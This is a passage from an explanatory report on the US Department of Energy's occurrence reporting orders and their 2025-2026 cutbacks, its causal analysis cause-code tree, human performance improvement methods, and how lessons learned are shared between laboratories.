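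DOE lists 27 criteria in seven groups, down from 70 in ten groups in the 2017 order, and does not use report levels. The number of criteria fell from 14 to 7 for personnel safety, 9 to 4 for the nuclear safety basis, 10 to 4 for facility status, 6 to 2 for environmental events, 14 to 5 for contamination and radiation, and 9 to 4 for transport. DOE kept the single criterion for operational emergencies and removed the groups for nuclear explosives, notices of violation from regulators, and management concerns.

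| Event | 2017 order | 2025 Nuclear Energy order |
|---|---|---|
| A worker gets a shock from a live terminal | High | Reportable |
| A worker finds the terminal live during a job, without touching it | Low | No criterion |
| A worker breaks an ankle and needs surgery, with a short hospital stay | Low | No criterion |
| Staff find a counterfeit part in a nuclear safety system | Low | Reportable |
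| A facility has lost all but one control against a criticality accident | High | No criterion; only the accident itself |
| Staff confirm that a facility has a safety question its approved analysis does not cover | Low | No criterion |
| Contamination on a worker's clothes, on site, exceeds ten times the reference value | Low | Only if the worker needs outside medical help |
| More than 100 gallons of oil spill | Informational | Only if the damage is significant |
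| Luck alone prevents a reportable injury | Informational | No criterion |

The second column assumes that no other criterion applies, and sites can add requirements in their local procedures. Even so, most of the reports DOE no longer requires are early warnings. For example, sites must still report an electric shock, but not the discovery of a live terminal. The most striking change is for criticality. Sites across the complex filed 24 reports on criticality controls in fiscal 2022 to 2025, and no criticality accident is publicly known from those years. Under the new criteria, sites would have to report such events only if they also met another criterion, such as the one for degraded safety equipment.

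DOE asks for more, however, about each event that is still reportable. A contractor must send a written report within two business days, a deadline that applied only to High events under the 2017 order, and must later submit a final report with any causes and corrective actions it has identified. But it now has four hours after categorization, rather than two, to make the first call to DOE. DOE also refers to an "Issues Management database" where the 2017 rules refer to ORPS. If sites under this order stop using ORPS, the Office of Nuclear Energy's count, 266 reports in fiscal 2022 to 2025, will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

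The current rules contain some errors. The deadline for the final report is 90 calendar days in a table but 60 in the text. A note about late safety tests refers to a separate criterion that does not exist, and a note about transport refers to Group 8, although there are only seven groups. All three errors remained after the October 2025 revision, which suggests that DOE shortened the older order quickly.

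DOE did not publish the Nuclear Energy orders at first. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), broadcast in January, revealed that DOE had shared more than a dozen of them with the companies in the program. The new versions were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected to DOE "relaxing its nuclear safety and security standards in secret". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said DOE was "taking a wrecking ball" to the oversight that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island. Both were criticizing the whole package. DOE replied that cutting unnecessary regulations would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It described the early copies as part of an iterative effort with the companies, but the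 copies NPR obtained had the word "Approved" on their covers.

The orders became public after NPR requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). Lyman called their release "long overdue".

### The August 2026 overhaul

DOE announced the overhaul, earlier known as Project Velocity, on 13 August 2026. It said it was updating "outdated and duplicative" requirements so that scientists could spend more time on their work, and acting on more than thirty years of recommendations from Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Academies and others. It promised to keep rigorous safety and security standards. DOE did not mention occurrence reporting in the announcement.

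Five days later, contract modification 062 took effect at Fermilab. The laboratory's list of directives marks Order 232.2A as removed on 18 August, along with Order 231.1B, which covered other safety reporting, including injury reports. In 2017, by contrast, DOE allowed more than eight months to add the new occurrence order to contracts.

It is publicly unclear whether DOE cancelled Order 232.2A outright, replaced it or merged it into another directive. The best evidence for cancellation comes from comparing Fermilab's list with a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In the letter, dated 20 November 2026, the signatories ask DOE's acting inspector general to evaluate the overhaul. They count 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, and object that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting" and formal ways to resolve disputes.

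Fermilab's list has eight orders removed on 18 August. Four dealt with security and sensitive information, and they appear to have been merged into a new order on the whole security program that entered the contract that day. The other four have no obvious successor: occurrence reporting, environment, safety and health reporting, the technical standards program, and the procedure for staff with differing professional opinions. The letter also mentions four cancelled directives, and three of these four orders match its complaints. DOE therefore probably cancelled Order 232.2A without a direct replacement.

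This is an inference, though. Berkeley Lab (2026) counts about 58 revised or cancelled directives, compared with 50 in the letter. DOE could also have moved some reporting duties into other orders it revised at the same time, such as those on emergency management and facility safety, both of which Fermilab adopted on 18 August.

DOE approved a new order on sharing operating experience on 5 August. *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026) still calls for headquarters to analyse occurrence reports and issue daily occurrence summaries and trend reports, which would make little sense if DOE intended the reports to stop. But these lines may be left over from the 2011 order that the new one replaces. The new text assigns the work to the "Office of Health, Safety and Security", the name of the responsible office in 2011, and cites an outdated version of DOE's order on directives.

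### What the laboratories follow now

The rules that apply now depend on each site's contract. A laboratory whose contract still includes Order 232.2A must keep following it even if DOE has cancelled the order.

The 2017 order was still in general use in early 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), an independent agency that reviews safety at the weapons sites, included it in its list of DOE standards in February. Berkeley Lab based the reporting chapter of its safety manual on that order. After the August announcement, the laboratory said it would bring its policies, procedures and training into line with the revised and cancelled directives over the following weeks and months. Facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy have their own order. Fermilab's list has no occurrence reporting order, but it does include DOE's orders on accident investigations and emergency management,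 so DOE should still hear about the most serious events there. It is unclear which rules now apply to the weapons plants and the cleanup sites.

It is also unclear whether ORPS is still running normally. DOE called it a "foundational" tool in January 2026, and sites whose contracts still require occurrence reports need somewhere to send them. A site without that requirement could presumably keep reporting voluntarily, or could record everything in its local issues management system.

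The signatories asked the inspector general's office to brief their committee staff within 30 days on the planned scope and timeline of the review. They also asked whether DOE carried out any safety assessment or risk analysis to justify the changes, whether contractors proposed or drafted the new wording, and whether the loss of standardized data will make it harder for DOE to detect worker exposures and other risks early. DOE could answer the first question for its 2003 revision by citing the back-fit analysis. Its 2026 announcement mentions a review by laboratory leaders and subject matter experts but no comparable analysis.

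Much now depends on how well contractors monitor themselves. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 26 August about the systems cleanup contractors use to oversee their own performance. Its full title includes a call for "clearer expectations" of those systems (GAO's *DOE Contracting*).

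## How does DOE explain why events happen?

DOE gives contractors that monitor themselves a technical standard on causal analysis, the structured investigation of why an occurrence happened. The standard includes a long list of cause codes. DOE also gives these contractors an approach to human error called human performance improvement (HPI), which it borrowed from the nuclear power industry. Over time DOE has rewritten the cause codes to match its thinking on HPI.

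### The standard and its status

From the start, DOE wanted to know why events happened. It wrote its *Root Cause Analysis Guidance Document* to go with the 1990 reporting order and called root cause analysis "central" to that order.

In October 2011, DOE approved a new standard, *Occurrence Reporting Causal Analysis* (2011), alongside that year's order. The order required contractors to investigate occurrences and state the causes using codes from a Causal Analysis Tree attached to the order. Contractors therefore had to use the codes even though the standard was voluntary. An older DOE listing shows that no directive invoked the standard.

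The 2017 order, as amended in 2019, does not require sites to use the standard or any particular method of investigation. In September 2024 DOE replaced the 2011 standard with *Causal Analysis* (2024), which is also voluntary. In the introduction, however, DOE writes that "a common framework must be used to report the causes" in ORPS. The sensible reading is that a site may choose its own method but should translate its findings into DOE's codes if it enters any causes. Sites have to enter causes only for High reports.

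Many staff still have to follow the method because their laboratory requires it. Berkeley Lab includes the cause tree as an appendix to the occurrence chapter of its safety manual, and it also has a *Causal Analysis Program Manual*. In 2012 it added a formal charter for each investigation, an opening meeting with the division director, and a fact check before the report becomes final.

### From the facts to a cause

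DOE wants the effort to match the seriousness of the event. For a small event, the first fact-finding meeting may be enough to explain what went wrong, while a serious one may need a team with several specialists. In outline, a full analysis under the 2024 standard has five steps:

1. Investigators draw a chart of the sequence as soon as somebody discovers the event. Events go in rectangles from left to right, and the conditions that affected them go in ovals above. Dashed outlines mark anything the investigators assume but cannot yet prove.
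2. They use one or more methods to find the causal factors, meaning the actions and conditions that caused the event or allowed it to happen.
3. They ask what in the organization explains each factor. They may also ask why nobody found the problem sooner, or why the response was poor.
4. They match each cause to a code, after reading the full description of the code as well as its short title.
5. They pass the causes to the people who choose corrective actions.

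DOE describes four methods in detail. One is the chart from step 1. In barrier analysis, investigators list each barrier that should have protected the person and record how it performed, why it failed and what difference the failure made. In change analysis, they compare the event with an occasion when the same job went well. DOE gives the example of a system that worked 99 times and failed on the hundredth. The fourth method, the "anatomy of an event", comes from HPI.

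DOE also briefly covers nine other methods, including the "five whys", in which an investigator keeps asking why until the next answer is hard to find. DOE considers it useful for quickly analyzing the apparent cause but does not prefer it for finding root causes. One likely reason is that each question gets a single answer, so the investigator follows one chain of causes and may miss others.

### The tree of cause codes

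DOE's causal analysis tree has seven branches, which divide into groups and then into individual causes. In the code A1B3C02, A1 is the branch for design and engineering problems, B3 is the group for design documents, and C02 means that a document was out of date. The 2024 version differs from the *Causal Analysis Tree* (2011) mainly in the human performance branch.

| Branch | Codes in 2011 | Codes in 2024 | Example |
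|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Design or engineering | 23 | 23 | Drawings not up to date |
| A2 Equipment or material | 26 | 26 | Shelf life exceeded |
| A3 Human performance | 20 | 26 | Right action on the wrong object (2024) |
| A4 Management | 56 | 56 | More emphasis on schedule than on doing a good job |
| A5 Communication | 25 | 25 | Instruction steps in the wrong order |
| A6 Training | 11 | 11 | Decision not to train |
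| A7 Other | 8 | 8 | Weather |
| Total | 169 | 175 | |

About a third of the codes in DOE's cause tree (counting "no cause is applicable" as a code) describe management failures, such as too few supervisors, late corrective action or poorly planned change. An investigator who works through the whole tree will therefore spend more time on the organization than on the worker. But an investigator in a hurry can pick one code from the human performance branch and close the case.

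### A cable strike, coded by hand

DOE illustrates several methods with an accident in which an acting pipefitter was using a jackhammer inside a building, at the site of a new sump, and hit a 13,200-volt cable. It analyses the barriers and the changes but assigns no codes. Here is one plausible set:

| What DOE found | Plausible code | Meaning of the code |
|---|---|---|
| The electrical system had changed, but the drawings had not | A1B3C02 | Design documents not up to date |
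| Field staff had no way to tell the people who kept the drawings | A5B4C07 | No communication method available |
| Nobody carried out the design and safety reviews | A1B4C01 | Independent review of the design inadequate |
| An environmental group, normally in a support role, ran the construction work | A4B1C07 | Responsibility not well defined |
| The planner and pipefitters did not know the requirements for indoor excavation | A6B1C02 | Training requirements not identified |
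| Nobody analysed the hazards of the job | A4B3C08 | Planning did not identify special conditions |

None of these six codes comes from the human performance branch. In its 2024 standard, DOE wants analysts to pair human performance codes with codes from other branches, so that the record shows both what somebody did and what in the organization led them to do it. An analyst might therefore pair the training code with A3B2C14, which covers applying a rule without considering its limits in a different situation. That code would fit if the planner treated the excavation as an ordinary indoor job, which the analyst would need to confirm by asking the planner.

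The pipefitter's missing protective equipment is harder to code. DOE writes that the worker "did not elect to wear appropriate PPE", which points towards A3B4C02, intentional violation. But in the next column of the same table, DOE notes that nobody had required any hazard controls for jackhammering. A4B3C11, inadequate work package preparation, is the better choice because a worker cannot violate a requirement that does not exist, and this one had no reason to expect a live cable. Two analysts could easily choose different codes from the same table, and the intentional violation code would blame the injured worker.

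### Would two analysts choose the same code?

DOE wants the tree to produce consistent coding so that sites can look for trends across many events. The obvious test is to have several analysts code the same reports independently and count how often they agree. DOE mentions no such test in its long account of why it revised the standard, and the evidence on consistency is indirect.

Some of the variation in how analysts code causes comes from overlaps in DOE's 2011 causal analysis tree. Suppose a technician forgets a step. The analyst could choose "Step was omitted due to mental lapse", "Incorrect performance due to mental lapse" or, if the technician thought the step was already done, "Omission / repeating of steps due to assumptions for completion". All three are skill-based errors, so a count of that whole group would be fairly reliable, but a count of any one code would depend on the analyst's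 habits.

DOE evidently saw the problem, because in 2024 it retired 12 of the 20 human performance codes and added 18 new ones. It retired "Incorrect performance due to mental lapse" because lapses cause several kinds of error and the code didn't explain how the error happened. DOE also acknowledged that none of the retired codes has a one-to-one replacement. Anyone who wants to track human error codes across the change will probably have to reread the old reports and recode them.

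In the same revision, DOE removed the examples and suggested corrective actions from the code descriptions, reasoning that an analyst who has found a specific cause should easily see what to fix. This may discourage analysts from using stock remedies, but it could also make coding less consistent, since examples help people apply a category in the same way.

### Human performance improvement and its origins

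DOE set out its approach to human error in the first volume of its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). Most of the content came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The handbook draws heavily on an INPO course text from 2002 and a manual from 2006. INPO also helped DOE launch its training courses, which DOE modelled on INPO's. DOE said in 2024 that it was revising both volumes, but it still listed the handbook in April 2026.

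In the handbook, DOE describes human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, and rejects the idea that an organization can solve its problems by getting rid of a few bad performers. Its model of an event has four elements:

- Latent organizational weaknesses are hidden faults in how an organization plans, trains, buys, designs or sets priorities. In the cable accident, the site had no way to get changes in the field onto the drawings.
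- Error precursors are conditions at the job that make a mistake more likely, such as time pressure, heavy workload, confusing displays, unclear roles or a departure from routine.
- Flawed controls are barriers that are missing or do not work. The excavation permit would have triggered other checks, but nobody requested one.
- The initiating action is what sets off the event. DOE defines it as an action "either correct, in error, or in violation", so it need not be a mistake. The pipefitter seems to have been doing the job he was given.

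The handbook's strategy is to reduce errors and manage controls, which DOE writes as Re + Mc → ØE, where ØE means zero significant events. The formula is a slogan and its terms can't be measured or added, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Fewer errors will make events less frequent, and only controls can limit the damage when an error still occurs.

### Three kinds of error, and how often they happen

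DOE classifies errors by how the person was thinking at the time. The engineer Jens Rasmussen devised the scheme, and the psychologist James Reason developed it further.

A skill-based error happens during a practised action that needs almost no thought. For example, an electrician means to open one breaker but opens the identical one next to it. A rule-based error happens when a person notices that something has changed and applies the wrong "if this, then that" rule, which may come from a written procedure, a colleague or experience. For example, a technician silences an alarm because it has always been false. In a knowledge-based error, the person has no rule that fits and has to reason from an incomplete understanding of the system.

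*Causal Analysis* (Hobbs, 2024) gives the usual error rates. Hobbs, who prepared these slides, is a member of the standard's writing team and works at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

| Type of error | Chance of error | Share of actual errors | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | Inattention |
| Rule-based | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | Misinterpretation |
| Knowledge-based | 1 in 2 | 15% | Inaccurate mental picture |

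The slide gives no source for these numbers. If the rates and shares describe the same work, 100 errors would consist of 25 from about 250,000 skill-based actions, 60 from about 60,000 rule-based actions, and 15 from only 30 knowledge-based actions. People would then be working without a familiar rule in only about one of every 10,000 actions. That is perhaps possible in a control room during a quiet shift, but it is hard to believe of a research laboratory.

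The mix of errors changes quickly if people face new problems more often. If 1% of actions were knowledge-based, 80% skill-based and 19% rule-based, about 95% of errors would be knowledge-based at the rates in the table. An AI developer's staff constantly deal with systems nobody has operated before, so the developer should not assume that most of its errors will be slips or misapplied rules. The 1-in-2 error rate for knowledge-based actions is also doubtful for its work, because new problems vary so much in difficulty.

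The distinction matters most in choosing a remedy. According to Hobbs, the most common corrective actions are revising the procedure, retraining the workers and increasing supervision, perhaps because "we don't really know what to fix". Retraining is unlikely to help the electrician at the wrong breaker, who already knew what to do, but changing the colour or shape of one of the breakers might.

The handbook discusses engineers separately because their mistakes can go unnoticed for years. A wrong calculation causes no immediate harm, so the engineer who made it may never find out and learn from it. DOE adds that engineers tend to be critical of others but not of themselves, and cites personality tests given to more than 300 new engineers and their mentors at the Savannah River Site over six years. About 70% fell into one "introverted/compliant/analytical" group. This result does not show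 that the group makes more errors. DOE's note on the study mentions a significant correlation with performance but does not give its size.

### Deciding when to blame somebody

DOE wants a "just culture", in which managers do not blame people for honest mistakes but do censure those who wilfully break the rules. The handbook includes three aids for telling the two apart, all of which closely follow Reason's work: a foresight test, a substitution test and a culpability decision tree.

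The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that colleagues would recognize as likely to lead to a dangerous mistake. In the substitution test, a manager imagines somebody else with similar training in the same situation. If the substitute would probably have done the same, punishing the person involved achieves nothing. Reason's decision tree combines these ideas in a series of questions about whether the person intended the act and the harm, whether drugs or alcohol played a part, whether the person knowingly broke an available and workable procedure, and whether the person has a history of unsafe acts.

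The pipefitter easily passes the substitution test, since any pipefitter with the same drawings would have started digging in the same place. In harder cases, the result depends on who applies the test. A manager who knows that somebody was hurt may overestimate how obvious the danger was at the time. Managers may also prefer an answer that leaves out their own decisions.

DOE's treatment of rule-breaking has become gentler. Its 2009 handbook defined a violation as "a deliberate, intentional act to evade" a known requirement. The 2024 definition covers action against known requirements "without the intent to cause harm or damage". The 2024 tree also has a new code, A3B3C07, for people who broke a requirement because they believed it was the best feasible option, which DOE groups with knowledge-based errors rather than intentional violations. DOE also dropped "Attitude/ psychological profile",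 which the 2011 tree listed as an example of how a worker's capability might fall short.

### The main tools

Most of HPI's tools are short routines for people about to do something that could go wrong. The four best known are:

- **Pre-job briefing.** The crew discusses the task before starting: the critical steps, the likely errors, the worst that could happen and what to do about it.
- **Self-check.** The worker pauses before an action and follows four steps: Stop, Think, Act, Review.
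- **Peer check.** A colleague watches and confirms that the worker is about to do the right thing to the right object.
- **Three-way communication.** The speaker gives an instruction, the listener repeats it, and the speaker confirms that the listener has it right. The cause tree has a code for leaving this out, A5B4C04.

DOE justifies the tools by citing people's mental limits. People can hold roughly five to nine items in short-term memory and concentrate on at most two or three things at once. They also tend to see what they expect to see. A checklist, a pause or a check by a second person takes little effort and compensates for some of these limits.

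The tools work only with information that somebody on the job already has. A self-check would have confirmed that the pipefitter was at the marked spot, and a colleague with the same drawings would have agreed. A briefing would have helped only if somebody in the room knew about the cable or the permit.

DOE is inconsistent about self-checks. The 2011 tree had a code for inadequate checking of one's own work, "Check of work was LTA" (less than adequate). DOE retired the code in 2024, explaining that people have difficulty recognizing their own errors, so a self-check is "inherently prone to be erroneous", and that only hindsight makes it look as if a check would have prevented the event. Both points are reasonable, but they are also reasons not to rely on self-checks, which the handbook recommends in several places. For a critical step, a check by somebody else is safer.

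### Are 80 percent of events due to human error?

According to the first chapter of DOE's handbook, human error accounts for about 80% of events and equipment failures for the other 20%. This is HPI's best-known statistic. DOE attributes 70% of those human errors to weaknesses in the organization and 30% to mistakes by individuals. By these figures, organizational weaknesses account for 56% of all events and individual mistakes for 24%. Quoting only the 80% easily leaves the impression that workers cause most events.

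DOE cites two books for these numbers, *Normal Accidents* by the sociologist Charles Perrow and Reason's *Human Error*. Neither is an obvious source for a figure covering all industries. The page DOE cites from Perrow is in his chapter on accidents at sea, and a main theme of his book is that investigators are too quick to blame operators when complex systems fail. Reason also argued that operators mostly inherit faults that designers and managers created earlier.

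DOE supports the claim with three sets of figures from nuclear power:

| Source | Events | Share involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Significant events, 1995–1999 | Three in four |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review | Fuel damage inside reactors | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory (INEEL), for the NRC | Events at licensed plants | 79% |

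All three figures are close to 80%, but they cover one industry and mostly its more serious events. The INEEL study examined how much people's actions contributed to risk in operating events. In a related report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, INEEL reviewed 37 events from a program that looks for possible precursors to reactor core damage. If the 79% comes from a sample of similar size, it represents about 29 events.

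Selecting serious events probably raises the share that involve human error. A nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so a serious event usually requires several failures. If each failure independently has a 50% chance of being a human error, then an event with one failure has a 50% chance of involving human error and an event with three failures has an 87.5% chance, even though people are no more error-prone in the second case.

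"Involving" human error is also different from being "due to" it. According to DOE, INEEL found that human error was "a causal factor" in 79% of events, so a broken valve could also have contributed to the same event. DOE's 80/20 split puts each event in only one category.

The 80% figure means little because the definition of human error is so broad. INEEL's *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001) counts inadequate engineering evaluations and poorly prepared work packages as latent errors. The NRC's 2002 edition replaced "Human Error" in the title with the more neutral "Human Performance". DOE observes in its 2024 standard that people create all systems that are not natural. On that view, a worn-out pump is also a human error, by whoever chose it or failed to replace it, and the share would be close to 100%. The percentage therefore depends on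 how far back investigators trace the causes.

The figures support the claim that some human decision is usually among the causes of a serious event. This is weaker than DOE's conclusion that "focusing efforts on reducing human error will reduce the likelihood of events". The figures do not show how many events workers would prevent by checking themselves more often. They also omit every case in which a person noticed a fault and prevented an event.

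### Does the approach work?

Evidence that HPI has made DOE's sites safer is thin. DOE makes the case for HPI in the handbook's introductory chapter, but gives no before-and-after figures from any of its sites and no controlled comparison there. It says that organizations using HPI report better quality, efficiency and productivity. It cites a book on organizations that rarely have accidents, a magazine article and a press release about Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and nuclear industry statistics that show falling costs and fewer significant events.

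The nuclear statistics are the most relevant because INPO's methods spread through that industry. But nearly every US plant took part, so there is no obvious comparison group. The industry also changed in other ways over the same period. For example, the NRC introduced a new system of plant oversight in 2000.

The 2024 standard lists only DOE's own orders and handbooks as references. It contains no data showing that better causal analysis leads to fewer repeat events, though this is plausible.

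A fair test of HPI would be difficult but possible. A contractor with many facilities could introduce HPI in some of them a year or two before the others and compare the results. It would need to measure something staff can hardly hide, such as injuries requiring hospital treatment. Reported errors or near misses would be a poor measure because HPI encourages people to report them, so success could make the numbers rise. DOE also describes HPI as "a distinct way of thinking" rather than a program, which makes it hard to say when a site has adopted it.

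### The criticism that HPI still targets the worker

HPI's critics accept much of its theory but argue that the practice does not follow from it. If 70% of human error comes from the organization, most of the effort should go into fixing the organization. Yet the eight tools the handbook lists for reducing error during the work itself are all things that workers do: self-checking, a questioning attitude, stopping when unsure, effective communication, following procedures, peer-checking, second-person verification and careful handovers.

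Advice that contractors share with each other has the same emphasis. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) writes in its HPI material that preventing human error involves training workers and leaders, and that people trained on a hazard are "far less likely to make errors". Better training would have helped the planner in the cable accident, who did not know about the excavation requirements. But training does not prevent a skilled person's slips, and the cable would still have been missing from the drawings.

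Todd Conklin, who worked at Los Alamos for many years, became one of the best-known advocates of a different approach, often called human and organizational performance. He kept DOE's starting point, that even the best people make mistakes, but put more weight on the circumstances of the work and on how managers react to failure. He argues that blame fixes nothing and that managers must choose between punishing people and learning from them.

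Its main practical tool is the learning team, a small group of people who do the work and meet with a facilitator, either after an event or before anything has gone wrong. They first describe how the job normally goes, including its shortcuts, missing parts and conflicting instructions, while the facilitator discourages them from proposing solutions. After a break, often overnight, they meet again to decide what would make the job safer. Managers are expected to act on what they hear.

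A barrier analysis of the cable accident starts with why nobody requested the permit. A learning team would ask the pipefitters how they usually find out what is under a floor. They might say that they rely on an older colleague's memory, or that they have never seen an indoor excavation permit on any job. Managers would then learn that the same accident could happen in any building on the site, which an investigation of a single job might miss.

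Learning teams also have weaknesses. They depend on people speaking freely, which people may not do in front of a supervisor or after a serious injury. The teams produce no standard codes, so headquarters analysts cannot easily compare sites. Without an independent investigator, a team may also share the rest of the workforce's blind spots. The public evidence for learning teams is mostly case stories and is no stronger than the evidence for HPI.

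HPI's defenders can fairly reply that the critics attack a poor version of it. DOE's handbook has whole chapters on controls and on leadership, and makes finding organizational weaknesses one of two main goals. Hobbs also quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, a leading critic of explanations that stop at human error, as saying that human error is where an investigation starts. Hobbs argues that knowing what kind of error somebody made shows investigators which part of the system to examine, and that an organization that fixes only the hardware and ignores the people will not keep improving.

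The other defence is practical, since repairing a faulty system for updating drawings can take years and people have to work with the existing drawings in the meantime. A worker who stops when something looks wrong may be the last barrier left. This is a good reason to teach the tools, but a site that teaches them still needs to fix the drawings, which is the more expensive part of the work.

DOE's rules allow a site to use a learning team for most occurrences and then have an analyst translate the team's findings into cause codes.

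## How do lessons pass from one laboratory to another?

A site that works out why an accident happened can fix its own equipment and procedures. Another laboratory benefits only if somebody writes the lesson down and somebody else reads it, decides whether it applies, and changes something. The Department of Energy (DOE) uses the term "operating experience" for information from past events and good practices inside or outside the department. It has had an order on sharing this information since 2006, when it told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that the order fulfilled a commitment to the board. Order 210.2A replaced that order in 2011, and Order 210.2B replaced 210.2A on 5 August 2026.

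### Six steps from event to change

The Department of Energy defines a lesson learned in the 2026 order as either a good practice worth repeating or a bad experience worth avoiding. The order describes a chain of roughly six steps:

1. Headquarters collects occurrence reports, accident investigations and material from sites, as well as reports from other agencies and industry.
2. Coordinators screen it. Every DOE office and every contractor under the order must name one, and DOE's coordinators work with subject experts to decide what matters to their organization.
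3. The Operating Experience Committee, in which DOE's coordinators take part, evaluates selected events in depth.
4. Sites and headquarters publish. A site must submit a lesson to the central database if it is relevant to other DOE facilities, sites or programs and could help them avoid incidents, perform better or save money.
5. Contractors act. They review certain headquarters notices and "consider incorporation into contractor activities and processes, as appropriate".
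6. DOE checks. Headquarters assesses the whole program once a year, and program and field offices assess their own.

Contractors have firmer duties to share lessons than to use them. A contractor must have a program and a coordinator, and must share lessons that pass both tests, but it only has to consider using other people's lessons. The contractor's part of the order also has no equivalent of step 6.

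This order only requires contractors to screen the three highest levels of headquarters notice, so a contractor could comply without ever opening a lesson from another site. Where the 2017 occurrence order still applies, it partly fills this gap by requiring the Facility Manager to pass on other sites' reports.

DOE's own offices have a wider duty to screen operating experience routinely. They must also have a formal process for evaluating it, a requirement they can meet by regularly taking part in the committee's reviews of outside events.

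### From the 2011 order to the 2026 order

The revision seems to have changed little. In the 2011 order, the Department of Energy stated the program's purpose and scope in almost the same words. The three levels of notice also match the definitions in DOE's 2012 *Operating Experience Level 1, 2, and 3 Documents*. In 2026, DOE even told sites to submit lessons to the "DOE Corporate Lessons Learned Database", which OPEXShare had already replaced.

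A site that followed the 2011 order therefore probably has few adjustments to make once its contract changes. Berkeley Lab's contractor assurance office, which also runs the lessons-learned program, is managing the changeover there.

It is easier to see what DOE has dropped by comparing the 2026 order with older documents, although some of these requirements may have gone before 2026:

- Until 2011, DOE sent out Safety Bulletins about potentially significant problems. Contractors had to tell headquarters whether the problem applied to them, even if the answer was no. The Department of Energy merged the bulletins into its Level 2 notices. Each of these must include a formal method of feedback, but the 2026 order does not specify what contractors must report.
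- In 2006, the Department of Energy gave its field offices six months to put the requirements into contracts, and made them responsible for overseeing contractors' programs. The 2026 order asks contracting officers to add the requirements "in a timely fashion". It does not list oversight of contractors' programs among the field offices' duties, though DOE's general oversight rules may cover it.
- In its technical standard on lessons learned, DOE (1999) asked coordinators to follow up on significant actions and to collect information on whether the program worked. DOE intended that standard to promote sharing and not to impose new requirements. The coordinators' duties in the 2026 order include neither task, and the standard is not among the order's references.

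### OPEXShare and the databases before it

DOE and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) once had separate web pages for lessons learned. DOE combined them into one site and began requiring readers to have an account. The combined site also carried data from the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which agencies and companies warn each other about defective and counterfeit parts.

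The Hanford site had its own platform, also called OPEXShare. By 2018 DOE was reposting lessons there for federal and contractor account holders, according to DOE's *Operating Experience Program* (2018). The department-wide OPEXShare opened in December 2020, and Hanford users could log in with their existing IDs, as Berkeley Lab's *Explore the New DOE OPEXShare Lessons Learned Database* (2021) explained to staff. DOE seems to have adopted a tool that Hanford had already tried.

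DOE OPEXShare lets users browse lessons by date, popularity, type or topic, and like, comment on and share them. Government and private users can register, according to DOE's *Lessons Learned Database*. At Berkeley Lab, the lessons-learned coordinator approves each staff member's account.

Project management lessons moved more slowly. According to DOE's program page, written under the 2011 order, staff were still entering them in the old database. Berkeley Lab's *Project Management Lessons Learned Are Now Easier to Find* (2025) reports that OPEXShare had added more of these lessons from other DOE laboratories by May 2025.

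### Notices, summaries and working groups

Headquarters also sends out its own documents. The 2026 order sets out what each kind requires in reply:

| Document | Who issues it | Reply required |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Experience Level 1 (OE-1) | Deputy Secretary | Formal report on actions taken, with confirmation that DOE's expectations are met or will be by a set date |
| Level 2 (OE-2) | Head of the headquarters safety office | Set by each notice |
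| Level 3 (OE-3) | Headquarters safety office | None |
| Operating Experience Summary | Same office | None |
| Data sheet on a counterfeit or defective item | Same office | None |
| Lesson learned report | Same office, from lessons written across DOE | None |

NNSA has more freedom than the rest of the department, because actions in a Level 2 notice are only recommendations for it.

DOE's *OE-3 2020-03* (2020), a Level 3 notice, explained a new federal purchasing rule that required contractors to check the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) and report counterfeit parts. DOE wrote that the notice "does not constitute contractual direction". A clause in new contracts made the rule binding, so the notice didn't need to create a duty. But no such clause covers a Level 3 notice about, say, a dangerous valve, so a site that receives one can file it without acting on it.

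DOE's program page also describes awareness notices, which headquarters uses to circulate trending safety issues quickly, for information only.

DOE's *Operating Experience Summaries* cover events or trends that other sites could learn from. Recent subjects include occurrence data for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, injury rates in 2024, and counterfeit items. In an archived 2008 version, DOE cautioned readers not to treat a summary as a substitute for the occurrence reports.

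Contractors also share lessons directly, mostly through their volunteer association, EFCOG. EFCOG's *Operations Working Group* lists small task teams on subjects such as lockout/tagout (isolating equipment from its energy sources and tagging it before work), safe conduct of work, and disciplined operations in research and development. EFCOG (2026) reports that it co-hosted a cleanup workshop in September 2025, attended by more than 600 people, and ran webinars on how member companies use digital tools.

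Hanford tried a more direct method, a telephone hotline for people cleaning up and dismantling contaminated buildings. Callers could get possible solutions in real time, and D&D KM-IT, a website for the same community, later stored the answers and took over the service. People call a hotline when they have a problem, whereas a published lesson must reach readers who may not have the problem yet.

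### What a lesson contains

A lesson in DOE's usual format has a title, a date and a contact, followed by four main blocks of text. Other fields hold the priority, keywords, any related occurrence report, and the names of the people who approved the lesson and checked it for classified information. The text blocks could look like this for the live circuit that electricians found at Los Alamos in 2020:

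| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson statement | Equipment with two power supplies can stay live after one has been locked out |
| Discussion | Electricians confirmed that a circuit was dead, then found two conductors live at 120 volts when they checked again the next day |
| Analysis | The planners had missed a second supply to the actuator |
| Recommended actions | Trace every supply before locking out an actuator, and test again before resuming work |

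The last field matters most to another site. An electrician elsewhere can follow it without knowing anything about Los Alamos.

### One kind of door at three sites

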